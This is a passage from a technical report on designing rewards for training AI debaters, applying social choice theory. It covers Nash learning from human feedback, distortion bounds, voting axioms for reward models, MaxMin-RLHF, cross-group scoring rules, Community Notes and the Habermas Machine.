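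Maximal lotteries handle exact duplicates of an argument, which share the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding a slightly different copy can still change the lottery, however close the copy is.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training a language model. It uses predictions of which of two outputs people would prefer, rather than a score for each output. The goal is a model whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player in the contest can do better by changing strategy alone. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium has to be a mixture of options when no option is majority-preferred.

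### What self-play rewards in a debate

Nash learning usually relies on self-play, as debate training does, and the two have the same kind of equilibrium when the debate reward is the vote share. Suppose each debater picks one of the available speeches and the judges say which of the two they prefer. If the first debater's vote share is *P*, the second's is 1 − *P*, and the first wins by a margin of *P* − (1 − *P*) = 2*P* − 1. A mixture of speeches that maximises the average vote share therefore also maximises the average margin. The game scored by this margin is the one that defines a maximal lottery, so if there is a Condorcet winner, both debaters choose it in equilibrium.

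Training against a fixed pool of opponents instead favors the speech with the highest Borda score, because a speech's average reward is then its average vote share against the pool. The opponents therefore determine which speech earns the most, even if the judges and the reward formula stay the same.

Suppose a model that debates itself starts by writing each of the original three speeches a third of the time. The average vote shares are 0.567 for *a*, 0.633 for *b* and 0.300 for *c*, so training first makes *b* more common and *c* less common. Once *c* falls below 20% of speeches, *a* gets a higher reward than *b*, and the model moves towards *a* until it writes almost nothing else. A designer who stopped training early might think the reward had taught the model to compromise.

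*b* would keep earning the most against a fixed pool with equal numbers of the three speeches. Mixing the two kinds of opponent also keeps *b* ahead throughout training if more than 60% of opponents come from that pool, because *c* then always makes up more than a fifth of them. But *b* wins only because the designer keeps a weak version of its argument in the pool, which is not a very principled way to reward compromise.

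Unlike the majority reward, the vote share gives no bonus for winning a majority in any one debate, but over long self-play it can still lead the model to the speech that a bare majority prefers.

The argument relies on several idealisations:

- Each debater writes a single speech without seeing the other's. In a real debate they respond to each other, so an option is a whole way of debating.
- Both debaters choose from the same speeches. If the designer assigns sides, speeches for the same side never meet. An option then has to include a speech for each side, and each debater has to argue each side half the time.
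- Training finds the equilibrium. In a voting cycle, a learning algorithm may keep moving from one speech to the next without settling on the right mixture.
- Nothing else affects the reward. In practice, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which changes the equilibrium.

Whether real debaters would follow the path from *b* to *a* is an open question.

### Distortion

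A comparison shows which of two speeches a judge prefers, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this missing information can lower average welfare. They assumed that each person has a hidden utility between 0 and 1 for each output and votes according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A person who gives two outputs utilities *u* and *v* prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*u* − *v*)</sup>). When β is large, people reliably choose the output they like better, even if they like it only slightly more.

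A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The table gives the results for large β. The last column covers training that limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

| Method | Distortion without a limit | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
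| Maximal lotteries or Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Borda or standard reward learning | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

For example, if β is 5, maximal lotteries guarantee at least 39% of the best achievable average utility, while Gölz and colleagues proved a guarantee of only 16% for Borda.

No method can avoid this loss entirely, because comparisons alone can't always show which output has the higher average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a small minority cares a great deal about one output and a large majority slightly prefers the others, yet every comparison splits evenly.

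These results favour Nash learning, but they concern average welfare, not support across groups. If the vote shares of the two example speeches were utilities, both speeches would average 0.58, so a method with a perfect distortion of 1 could choose either.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. They tested an alternative that can give different groups different outputs. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. A debater can't use this method, because everyone on a panel hears the same speech.

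Collecting more than one comparison from each judge could help. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is. A designer could then choose a goal other than average welfare. This is another reason to link each judge's verdicts across debates.

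### When reward models break voting axioms

In social choice theory, an axiom is a property that a voting rule ought to have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two of them:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every judge prefers one output to another, the first gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the rewards follow it.

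Borda satisfies the first axiom but not the second. On the original panel, the majority ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, but Borda puts *b* first.

The Borda result assumes that each speech can have any score. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can score speeches no judge has seen. Ge and colleagues proved that a broad class of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can break both axioms when rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features. A linear reward model can therefore give the lower score to a speech that every judge prefers.

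Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that has one judge, two features and a limit on the size of the weights. For illustration, suppose the judge gives the features weights of 0.1 and 1.

| Speech | Features | Judge's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0.100 | About 1 |
| Second | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
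| Third | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | About −0.01 |

The judge prefers the third speech to the second, but the fitted reward reverses them. The first speech differs greatly from the others on the first feature, so the fit improves most when nearly all the weight goes on that feature. The other two speeches are so alike that reversing them barely worsens the fit. With several judges, disagreement can have the same effect as a limit on the weights, because large weights make the model assign a very low probability to the verdicts of the judges on one side.

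Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Changing the training data can help, because a linear reward preserves unanimous preferences if the differences between compared outputs are all the same size and spread evenly over every direction. Real debate transcripts are unlikely to meet this condition, but a designer could get closer to it by reweighting the data.

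Another solution is to change the ranking method. Ge and colleagues proposed filling the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the output with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms if a linear reward can represent every judge's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption by allowing a small correction to each output's reward. New outputs have no correction, so the method also tries to make the linear part as accurate as possible. On a dataset of deliberations, the linear part broke the axioms 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

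The two axioms are not equally useful for contested questions. A reward model that reverses a preference shared by every judge is clearly wrong, and designers can check for this with pairs on which all groups agree. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to rank arguments as the majority does, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is always desirable. If each judge holds one of two outlooks, the axiom can require the reward to switch completely from one to the other as support crosses 50%.

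### Judges who misreport their preferences

Under Borda, judges can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting dishonestly. Group A's favourite speech, *a*, loses to *b* with a Borda score of 0.6 to 0.7. If 21 of the 60 judges in group A falsely say they prefer *c* to *b*, then *b* wins only 79% of votes against *c*, and its Borda score falls to (0.40 + 0.79) / 2 = 0.595. Speech *a* now wins, even though nobody changed their vote on any comparison involving *a*.

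Fleisig and colleagues simulated strategic voting on the LMArena data and found that strategic votes equal to less than 2% of the total could raise many chatbots by two or three places. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that two methods designed for diverse judges also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. One maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. With the other, a single strategic person can make the result arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

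In a single debate with two sides, if the reward is the vote share, judges who care only about that debate do best by voting for the side they prefer. The incentive to lie appears when a designer pools verdicts on many speeches to train a reward model. Paid judges may not know or care how the designer uses their votes, but people with strong views on euthanasia might. An and Du suggest rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as those that always choose a Condorcet winner. On the original panel, such a rule would choose *a* even if every judge voted honestly, so it would remove the incentive to lie but also lose the compromise.

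Another rule, random dictatorship, picks one judge at random and adopts that judge's favourite. No judge can gain by lying, because their ranking matters only if they are picked, and then honesty gets them their first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as a central example of a rule with this property. On the original panel, the rule would choose *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time, in proportion to the groups' sizes. Kim and colleagues show that software can't calculate these proportions from pooled comparisons alone, but a designer can calculate them by recording each judge's ranking.

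Random dictatorship doesn't work as a reward, though. If a debater earned 1 whenever a randomly chosen judge liked its speech best, *a* would earn 0.6 on average and *b* 0.4, so a debater trained to maximise that reward would learn to write *a* every time.

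## Rewarding arguments that every group accepts

If the reward is an average of votes, a debater can make up for losing one group by winning more of another. A cross-group rule limits this by giving a higher reward for support spread over the groups than for the same amount of support concentrated in one. It should therefore favour the cross-group speech, even though both example speeches win 58 of 100 votes.

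A rule for rewarding arguments that every group accepts combines the groups' vote shares into a single reward. The shares can come from real judges with group labels or from a model that predicts their votes.

### Three ways to combine group shares

| Rule | One-group speech | Cross-group speech |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share of the whole panel | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Lowest group share | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Product of group shares | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
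| Population-weighted geometric mean | 0.90<sup>0.6</sup> × 0.10<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 0.37 | 0.60<sup>0.6</sup> × 0.55<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 0.58 |

Rewarding the lowest group share borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society should arrange its institutions to make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Here the worst-off group is the one the speech persuades least. Votes have little in common with the income and liberties Rawls had in mind, but in both cases gains for others count only if the worst-off group gains too.

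The product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. In a debate, zero support corresponds to having no deal. Proportional changes in support are what count under this rule, so doubling a speech's support in group B from 10% to 20% exactly offsets halving its support in group A from 90% to 45%.

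The population-weighted geometric mean raises each group's share to the power of that group's fraction of the panel, then multiplies the results. This is equivalent to assigning each of the 100 judges their group's share, multiplying all 100 numbers and taking the hundredth root. Like the product, it responds to proportional changes in the shares, but it gives equal weight to each judge rather than each group.

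The average, the geometric mean and the lowest share all belong to one family. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, took the family's formula from welfare economics. Applied to groups, it is

(Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> × *s*<sub>g</sub><sup>1−α</sup>)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

where *w*<sub>g</sub> is a group's fraction of the panel, *s*<sub>g</sub> is its vote share and α sets how much the designer dislikes inequality between groups. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. As α approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it gives the lowest share. At α = 2 the one-group speech scores 0.21 and the cross-group speech 0.58. A designer who finds the lowest share too strict and the average too lax can therefore choose something in between.

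The rules also give different incentives to a model that already leans towards group A. For the one-group speech, one more vote from group B raises the geometric mean about nine times as much as one more vote from group A, and the product 13.5 times as much. If the reward is the lowest share, another vote from group A adds nothing.

### How far a small group can block a speech

Suppose a panel has 90 judges in one group and 10 in another. One speech persuades 80% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller. Another persuades 30% of each group.

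| Rule | 80% and 10% | 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share of the whole panel | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lowest group share | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Product of group shares | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Population-weighted geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Scoring by either the lowest share or the product ranks a speech that 70 judges reject above one that 73 accept, because of ten judges' votes. A designer may want this if the debate is about a policy that mainly affects those ten, but probably not if they are simply the ten most stubborn judges.

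The geometric mean gives a small group much less power, unless nobody in the group supports a speech. Then the group's share is zero and so is the reward, however small the group. The usual fix is to add one imaginary yes vote and one imaginary no vote to each group. Ten judges who all vote no then have a share of 1/12, which multiplies the reward by about 0.78 instead of by zero.

Because the product counts groups rather than people, it also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If the designer splits group B into two halves that vote alike, the one-group speech scores 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.009, and group B's opinion counts twice. The geometric mean and the lowest share don't change. But under the lowest-share rule, any faction listed as its own group can hold the reward down. A designer who uses the product or the lowest share should therefore be ready to defend the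 list of groups.

### The cost of small panels

The scores above assume that the designer knows each group's true support. In training, each debate gets only a few verdicts, so the lowest share comes out too low.

Suppose half of each group supports a speech, and the panel has three judges from each group. One group will often give the speech fewer votes than the other by chance, and the rule always uses the lower count. Both groups give at least one vote with probability (7/8)<sup>2</sup>, at least two with probability (1/2)<sup>2</sup>, and all three with probability (1/8)<sup>2</sup>. These probabilities add up to the expected minimum, which is 1.03 votes out of three, or a share of 0.34 instead of the true 0.50.

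Training only compares speeches, so an error of the same size for every speech would do no harm. But this error is largest when the groups' support is nearly equal, the outcome the rule is meant to encourage.

| True support in A and B | True lowest share | Expected lowest share, three judges per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% and 55% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 70% and 45% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
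| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The cross-group speech still scores much higher than the one-group speech. But the last two rows are in the wrong order, because on panels this small the rule gives a higher reward for winning 70% of one group and 45% of the other than for winning half of each.

Adding judges to each group brings the expected lowest share closer to a speech's actual support, but adding groups lowers it. For a speech with 50% support in every group, the expected lowest share is about 0.45 with two groups of 30 judges and 0.18 with five groups of three.

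The product doesn't have this problem. If the judges vote independently, the expected product of two observed shares equals the product of the true shares, even with one judge per group. The geometric mean does have it, because an eighth of the time, none of the three judges from a group with 50% support will vote for the speech, which makes the mean zero. A designer who wants to use the lowest share or the geometric mean should pool many judges' verdicts on the same speech before applying the formula, or apply it to predicted group shares. Predictions don't fully remove the problem, since the lowest of several predictions tends to be an underestimate.

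### MaxMin-RLHF

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, adapted it to raise the reward of the least satisfied group. Their method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models and works as follows:

1. The software assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
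2. It retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle.
3. At each step of training the language model, it finds the group whose average reward is lowest and updates the model to raise that group's reward.

In a small experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

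A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 simulate the users. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the choices of both about equally well (66.8% and 70.4%). When one group was ten times larger than the other, the reward model's accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat the original model's on one of the three datasets, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences.

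| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, group 1 ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The contrast with the bottom row is large but not quite fair, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained the MaxMin reward models on data from users divided evenly between the groups. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group over a single reward trained on equal groups was 8 points here and 2 to 3 points on the other two datasets. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences that small could be chance.

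The film-review groups also did not really conflict, since a review can easily be both short and positive. It is much harder for a debater to satisfy two groups that disagree about whether a person may ever choose to die.

### When the worst-off group is also a small one

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, a minority had to be roughly 20% before it fared about as well as the majority. The objective is supposed to protect small groups, but each reward model learns only from its own group's choices, so a small minority's reward model is inaccurate. The language model then ends up serving preferences that the minority doesn't have.

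The proposed alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups have some values in common. One layer of the reward model learns a set of traits from everyone's choices, and each group gets its own weights on those traits. The minority's data then only has to be enough to estimate that group's weights.

The team tested this on two tasks where the groups partly agreed. For film reviews, the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted positive ones that were also fairly short. For school mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed ones. The table shows the minority's average score.

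| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On both tasks, sharing helped more when the minority supplied at most 10% of the data than when it supplied more. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the method with the shared layer once the minority supplied 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared layer only obscured how it differed from the majority. Neither method came close to the scores from training with the true rewards.

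A debate designer's cheapest remedy is to recruit more judges from small groups. A group's share of the judges who supply training data doesn't have to match its weight in the reward. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample of 200 judges contains ten of its members, which is too few to reveal much about the group's moral outlook, whatever the method. The designer can recruit 60 members instead and still give the group a weight of 0.05 in the geometric mean.

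### Scoring each speech or the average over many

MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest group's average reward across all the model's outputs. Rewarding each output for its lowest group share is different, and the difference matters in a debate.

Suppose a debater alternates between a speech that persuades 95% of group A and 20% of group B and one that persuades 20% of A and 95% of B. It averages 57.5% in both groups, so it scores higher on the MaxMin objective than a debater that always gives the cross-group speech, whose lowest average is 55%. Yet each of its speeches fails to persuade 80% of one group. A designer who wants each argument to persuade both groups has to take the minimum within each debate and then average over debates, which makes the problem with small panels harder to avoid.

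Averages do suit some purposes. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) study a system that picks a statement at random, with probabilities chosen to maximise the product of each person's average satisfaction. A known theorem guarantees that no coalition can object to such a lottery in a specific sense. If 40% of the people could assign 40% of the probability however they liked, they could not make one member of their group better off without making another worse off.

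If one speech pleases only group A and another pleases only group B, this lottery picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Random dictatorship gives the same split, which is fair to the groups over the long run, but neither speech is acceptable to both groups.

### Writing statements for people who disagree

Google DeepMind has run the longest series of experiments with real people, though on joint statements rather than debates. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Each person wrote a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate. The software used a welfare function to combine these predictions into a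 score for each candidate, and chose the one with the highest score.

When the welfare function was the plain average, people preferred the chosen statements to those of the same model without the extra training more than 70% of the time. They also rated the best of the model's statements above the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. When a question had split a group, at least one statement won every member's support 40.8% of the time. The statements also depended on which opinions the model received. When the team silently left out a person's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

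The team also compared the average, the product and the minimum as welfare functions and found no reliable difference between them. Statements chosen for the highest minimum didn't please the least satisfied member any better. In the one statistically clear comparison, they scored lower on the minimum than statements chosen by the average. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the average had already won over dissenters, so all three functions were picking similar statements. Prediction error may also have contributed, since the minimum over four or five people depends on a single uncertain prediction.

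This is only a mild warning against expecting too much from the choice of formula, because the software was picking from 16 finished statements. A debater trained over thousands of steps has many more chances to move towards whatever earns more reward, so the formula could matter more there.

Blair and Larson optimized harder, using software that builds a statement a few words at a time and keeps the openings that score best for the least satisfied person, as simulated by a language model. The score is perplexity, roughly how surprising the statement would be as an expression of that person's opinion, so lower is better. Their best search averaged 2.87 for the least satisfied person, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four finished statements. But no people rated the results, the study covered three topics, and the same kind of model both guided the search and scored its output. When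 they checked the model's scores against human ratings of statements about abortion, the scores tracked people's agreement only weakly. They also say that a search that looks just one word ahead may choose noncommittal words. A designer would have to test whether cross-group rewards make debaters vague.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's later system, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes an opinion in private. The system writes candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them and holds a simulated election in which each member's vote counts equally. The members then privately criticise the winning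 statement, and the system writes revised versions.

In 75 groups, members compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator who could earn a bonus for winning. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals.

The discussions also changed some people's minds. In the first of three main cohorts, the proportion of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another experiment, where people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement within groups didn't rise.

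The most relevant result here is that minorities gained influence without any rule that favoured them, because they could say what was wrong with their group's draft statement. Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of each text to estimate where a statement fell between the majority's opinions and the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the members, and 0.36 in the revised ones. In tests with all three cohorts, people preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

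Even so, opinions drifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The team found no sign that seeing more statements on the majority's side caused the drift. A designer who counts changed minds as success should still expect more people to switch to the majority's side than to the minority's.

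A debater can't copy this method directly, because it has to argue the side it has been given. A joint statement can say that the group is divided and set out both views, and people may endorse it because it is a fair record. But a designer could still ask dissenting judges to write a sentence on what they objected to, and let the debater revise its speech before the panel votes again.

### Community Notes

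The most widely used cross-group score is the one behind Community Notes on X. Anyone who joins the programme can write a note that adds context to a misleading post, and other members rate whether the note is helpful. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) uses the term bridging-based ranking for methods like this, which promote content that builds trust and understanding across divides. In practice, this is usually content approved by people who tend to disagree. The paper stresses that the aim is better conflict, not making everyone believe the same things.

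Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm under the programme's original name. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how often people rate notes helpful overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. Each viewpoint is a single number that the software calculates from the ratings alone. If the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the prediction. The note term covers the remaining approval and is the note's score. A note appears on X if its score is at least 0.40.

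Suppose the example speeches are notes, the judges in group A have a viewpoint of 1, those in group B have −1, and all are equally generous. Leaving out the constant terms, a speech with a note term of *n* and a viewpoint of *f* has a share of *n* + *f* in group A and *n* − *f* in group B. The note term *n* is therefore the average of the two shares, with each group weighted equally however many judges it has. It is 0.50 for the one-group speech and 0.575 for the cross-group speech.

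In this idealised case, then, the score is no stricter than an evenly split jury. A speech that wins 95% of group A and 30% of group B scores 0.625 and beats the cross-group speech. The lowest share and the product both put it behind. (The population-weighted geometric mean puts it slightly ahead, at 0.60 to 0.58, because it has so much more support overall.)

The algorithm is stricter when the ratings come mostly from one side. While fitting the terms, the software penalises large values, and the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so it attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint. Suppose only group A's judges have rated a speech, and they liked it more than their usual generosity would predict. The best fit puts only a sixth of that extra approval in the note term and attributes the rest to shared viewpoint, so the speech can't get a high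 score until people with opposing viewpoints have rated it.

Some details would cause trouble on moral questions:

- The software uses a single viewpoint number, so it captures only the main line of division. A religious minority that sits in the middle of that line but rejects both camps' assumptions has no protection.
- Before the final calculation, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than two-thirds of the time. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removed about half of all raters. On factual notes it keeps out careless and hostile raters, but on a moral question it would also remove people who sincerely reject what both camps accept.
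- It needs many ratings from each person. Even after leaving out the least active, raters in the 2022 data averaged 38 ratings each.

### How well the notes worked

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X) tested the algorithm in surveys that showed people misleading posts with or without a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim. Notes chosen by a simple supermajority of at least 84% of raters made people 22% less likely to agree. Both parties also found the algorithm's notes more helpful than the baselines, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

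In a second survey, in April 2022, the effect on agreement was 26%. The team had used the first survey to help choose this algorithm from several, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's performance, and the second survey included notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter. The score was designed to favor notes that people in both parties find helpful, and it narrowed the gap between the parties but didn't close it: nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes in the second survey helpful. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share that post.

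Peng and Grimmelmann (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024) reviewed the evidence since then. They conclude that the notes are accurate and persuasive and reduce sharing, but often arrive too late to stop a false claim's early spread, perhaps because the algorithm waits for too many ratings. They also warn that people may be able to game the algorithm. This risk is greater for a reward, because a debater in training would look for such weaknesses over thousands of debates.

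Community Notes deals with factual claims. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a test on a bitter moral and political conflict. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote and voted on statements. The project's organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides, and wanted each to have equal influence despite their different numbers.

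They used both the lowest group share and the Community Notes model to find promising statements. They didn't rely on the lowest share alone because they were also grouping people by traits such as age, gender and religiosity. With so many groups, a wrong prediction about one group could exclude a statement that all three sides would have accepted. A language model then rewrote the selected statements more clearly, and everybody voted.

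Each of the final statements won at least 84% support on every side. Five demands to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, won at least 90%. The participants had all chosen to work for peace, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. But it shows that the lowest share of support in any group can be high even when the groups are on opposite sides of a war.

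### Can a group veto a correct moral view?

The most serious objection to cross-group rules is that they give a veto to people who are wrong. In a society that practises slavery, a panel judging a debate about it might have 60 judges who hold no slaves and 40 who do. The debater for abolition could argue that no one may own another person, or that free labour is more profitable.

| Speech | Non-slaveholders | Slaveholders | Overall vote share | Lowest group share | Geometric mean |
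|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one may own another person | 95% | 2% | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Free labour pays better | 70% | 15% | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Averaging the votes rewards the moral argument, while both cross-group rules reward the economic one. The economic argument wins over more slaveholders, but it leaves out the reason slavery is wrong, and a model trained with either cross-group rule would learn to leave that reason out.

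The objection is partly mistaken about what the reward does. If the designer assigns sides, training compares speeches for the same side, so the slaveholders' general hostility to abolition doesn't count against the debater. The debater learns to defend abolition as persuasively as it can to people who resist it. A view that nearly everyone rejects also fares badly under any rule that counts votes, including a simple majority. The veto makes a difference only when a view is popular in one group and unpopular in another.

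Peng and Grimmelmann offer the best positive reply, although they were writing about false claims online. Suppose group A tends to believe a false claim and group B doesn't. A correction that only group B likes will change nobody's mind, since group B never believed the claim. A response that only group A likes probably doesn't correct it. They argue that only a correction both groups approve of can be both right and effective. By the same reasoning, an argument for abolition that appeals only to people who already favour abolition accomplishes little.

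Only part of the reply applies to moral questions. An argument still has to reach the people who disagree in order to change anything. But when a correction addresses a false claim, group B's approval is some evidence that the correction is accurate, because group B is right about the facts. With a moral claim, no group's approval can be evidence of this kind unless the designer has already decided which group is right. Without that decision, approval from both groups shows that an argument is widely acceptable, but it can still miss the most important point.

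A designer can weaken the veto by using the geometric mean with imaginary votes, and weaken it further by mixing that mean with the overall vote share. It also helps to treat a low cross-group score as a fact about how a speech was received, never as a verdict on the side it defended. These measures don't help people who aren't on the panel. The panel in the example has no enslaved people. If they had been a third group, they would have had a veto too under the lowest-share reward.

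## Making a cross-group reward work between two opponents

The lowest group share and the geometric mean both favour widely spread support when a designer scores one debater on its own. In a debate, though, every vote for one debater is a vote the other doesn't get. Designers also usually want the contest to be zero-sum, so that each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but this conflicts with the aim of rewarding widely spread support.

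### Why a zero-sum reward becomes a weighted average

The derivation here is original to this report. Suppose every judge must pick a side, so a debater with a share *p*<sub>g</sub> of the votes in group g leaves its opponent with 1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>. The software calculates each debater's reward by applying the same function *F* to that debater's group shares. The two rewards always add up to zero, as in the formal model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019). *F* also has diminishing returns, so extra votes are worth less to a debater that already has many.

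The conflict arises even with a single group. With diminishing returns, a rise from 10% to 20% is worth more than a rise from 80% to 90%. When one debater rises from 80% to 90%, its opponent falls from 20% to 10% and loses more reward than the debater gains, so the contest isn't zero-sum.

The general proof uses the concavity of *F*, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. For any two outcomes *p* and *q*, if *m* is the outcome halfway between them, then *F*(*m*) is at least the average of *F*(*p*) and *F*(*q*).

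1. Because the contest is zero-sum, *F*(1 − *p*) = −*F*(*p*) for every outcome *p*.
2. The opponent's shares at *m* lie halfway between its shares at *p* and *q*. Concavity therefore applies to the opponent too: *F*(1 − *m*) ≥ ½*F*(1 − *p*) + ½*F*(1 − *q*).
3. Substituting from step 1 gives −*F*(*m*) ≥ −½*F*(*p*) − ½*F*(*q*), so *F*(*m*) is at most the average of *F*(*p*) and *F*(*q*). A function with this property is convex.
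4. Since *F*(*m*) is both at least and at most that average, it equals it. *F* has no curvature, so *F*(*p*) = *c* + Σ *b*<sub>g</sub> *p*<sub>g</sub> for some fixed numbers *c* and *b*<sub>g</sub>.

If winning votes never lowers the reward, no *b*<sub>g</sub> is negative, and *F* is a weighted average of the group shares, up to scale and an added constant. The same holds for constant-sum rewards. A debater can then always make up for losses in one group with gains in another.

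A designer might try to get around this by subtracting the opponent's score from the debater's own. With two groups, the opponent's lowest share is 1 minus the debater's highest share. The difference is therefore

lowest share − (1 − highest share) = *p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> − 1

which is the plain sum of the two shares, minus 1. The cross-group element has vanished. The product of the shares isn't concave, so the proof doesn't cover it, but subtracting the opponent's product gives exactly the same formula. With three or more groups, subtracting the lowest shares leaves the lowest share plus the highest minus 1, which ignores every group in between.

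Using a different reward function for each debater doesn't solve the problem either. If one debater receives its lowest group share and the other receives the remainder, the second debater's reward equals its own highest group share, so it needs to win over only one group. A model that practises both roles would learn to unite the panel in the first role and divide it in the second.

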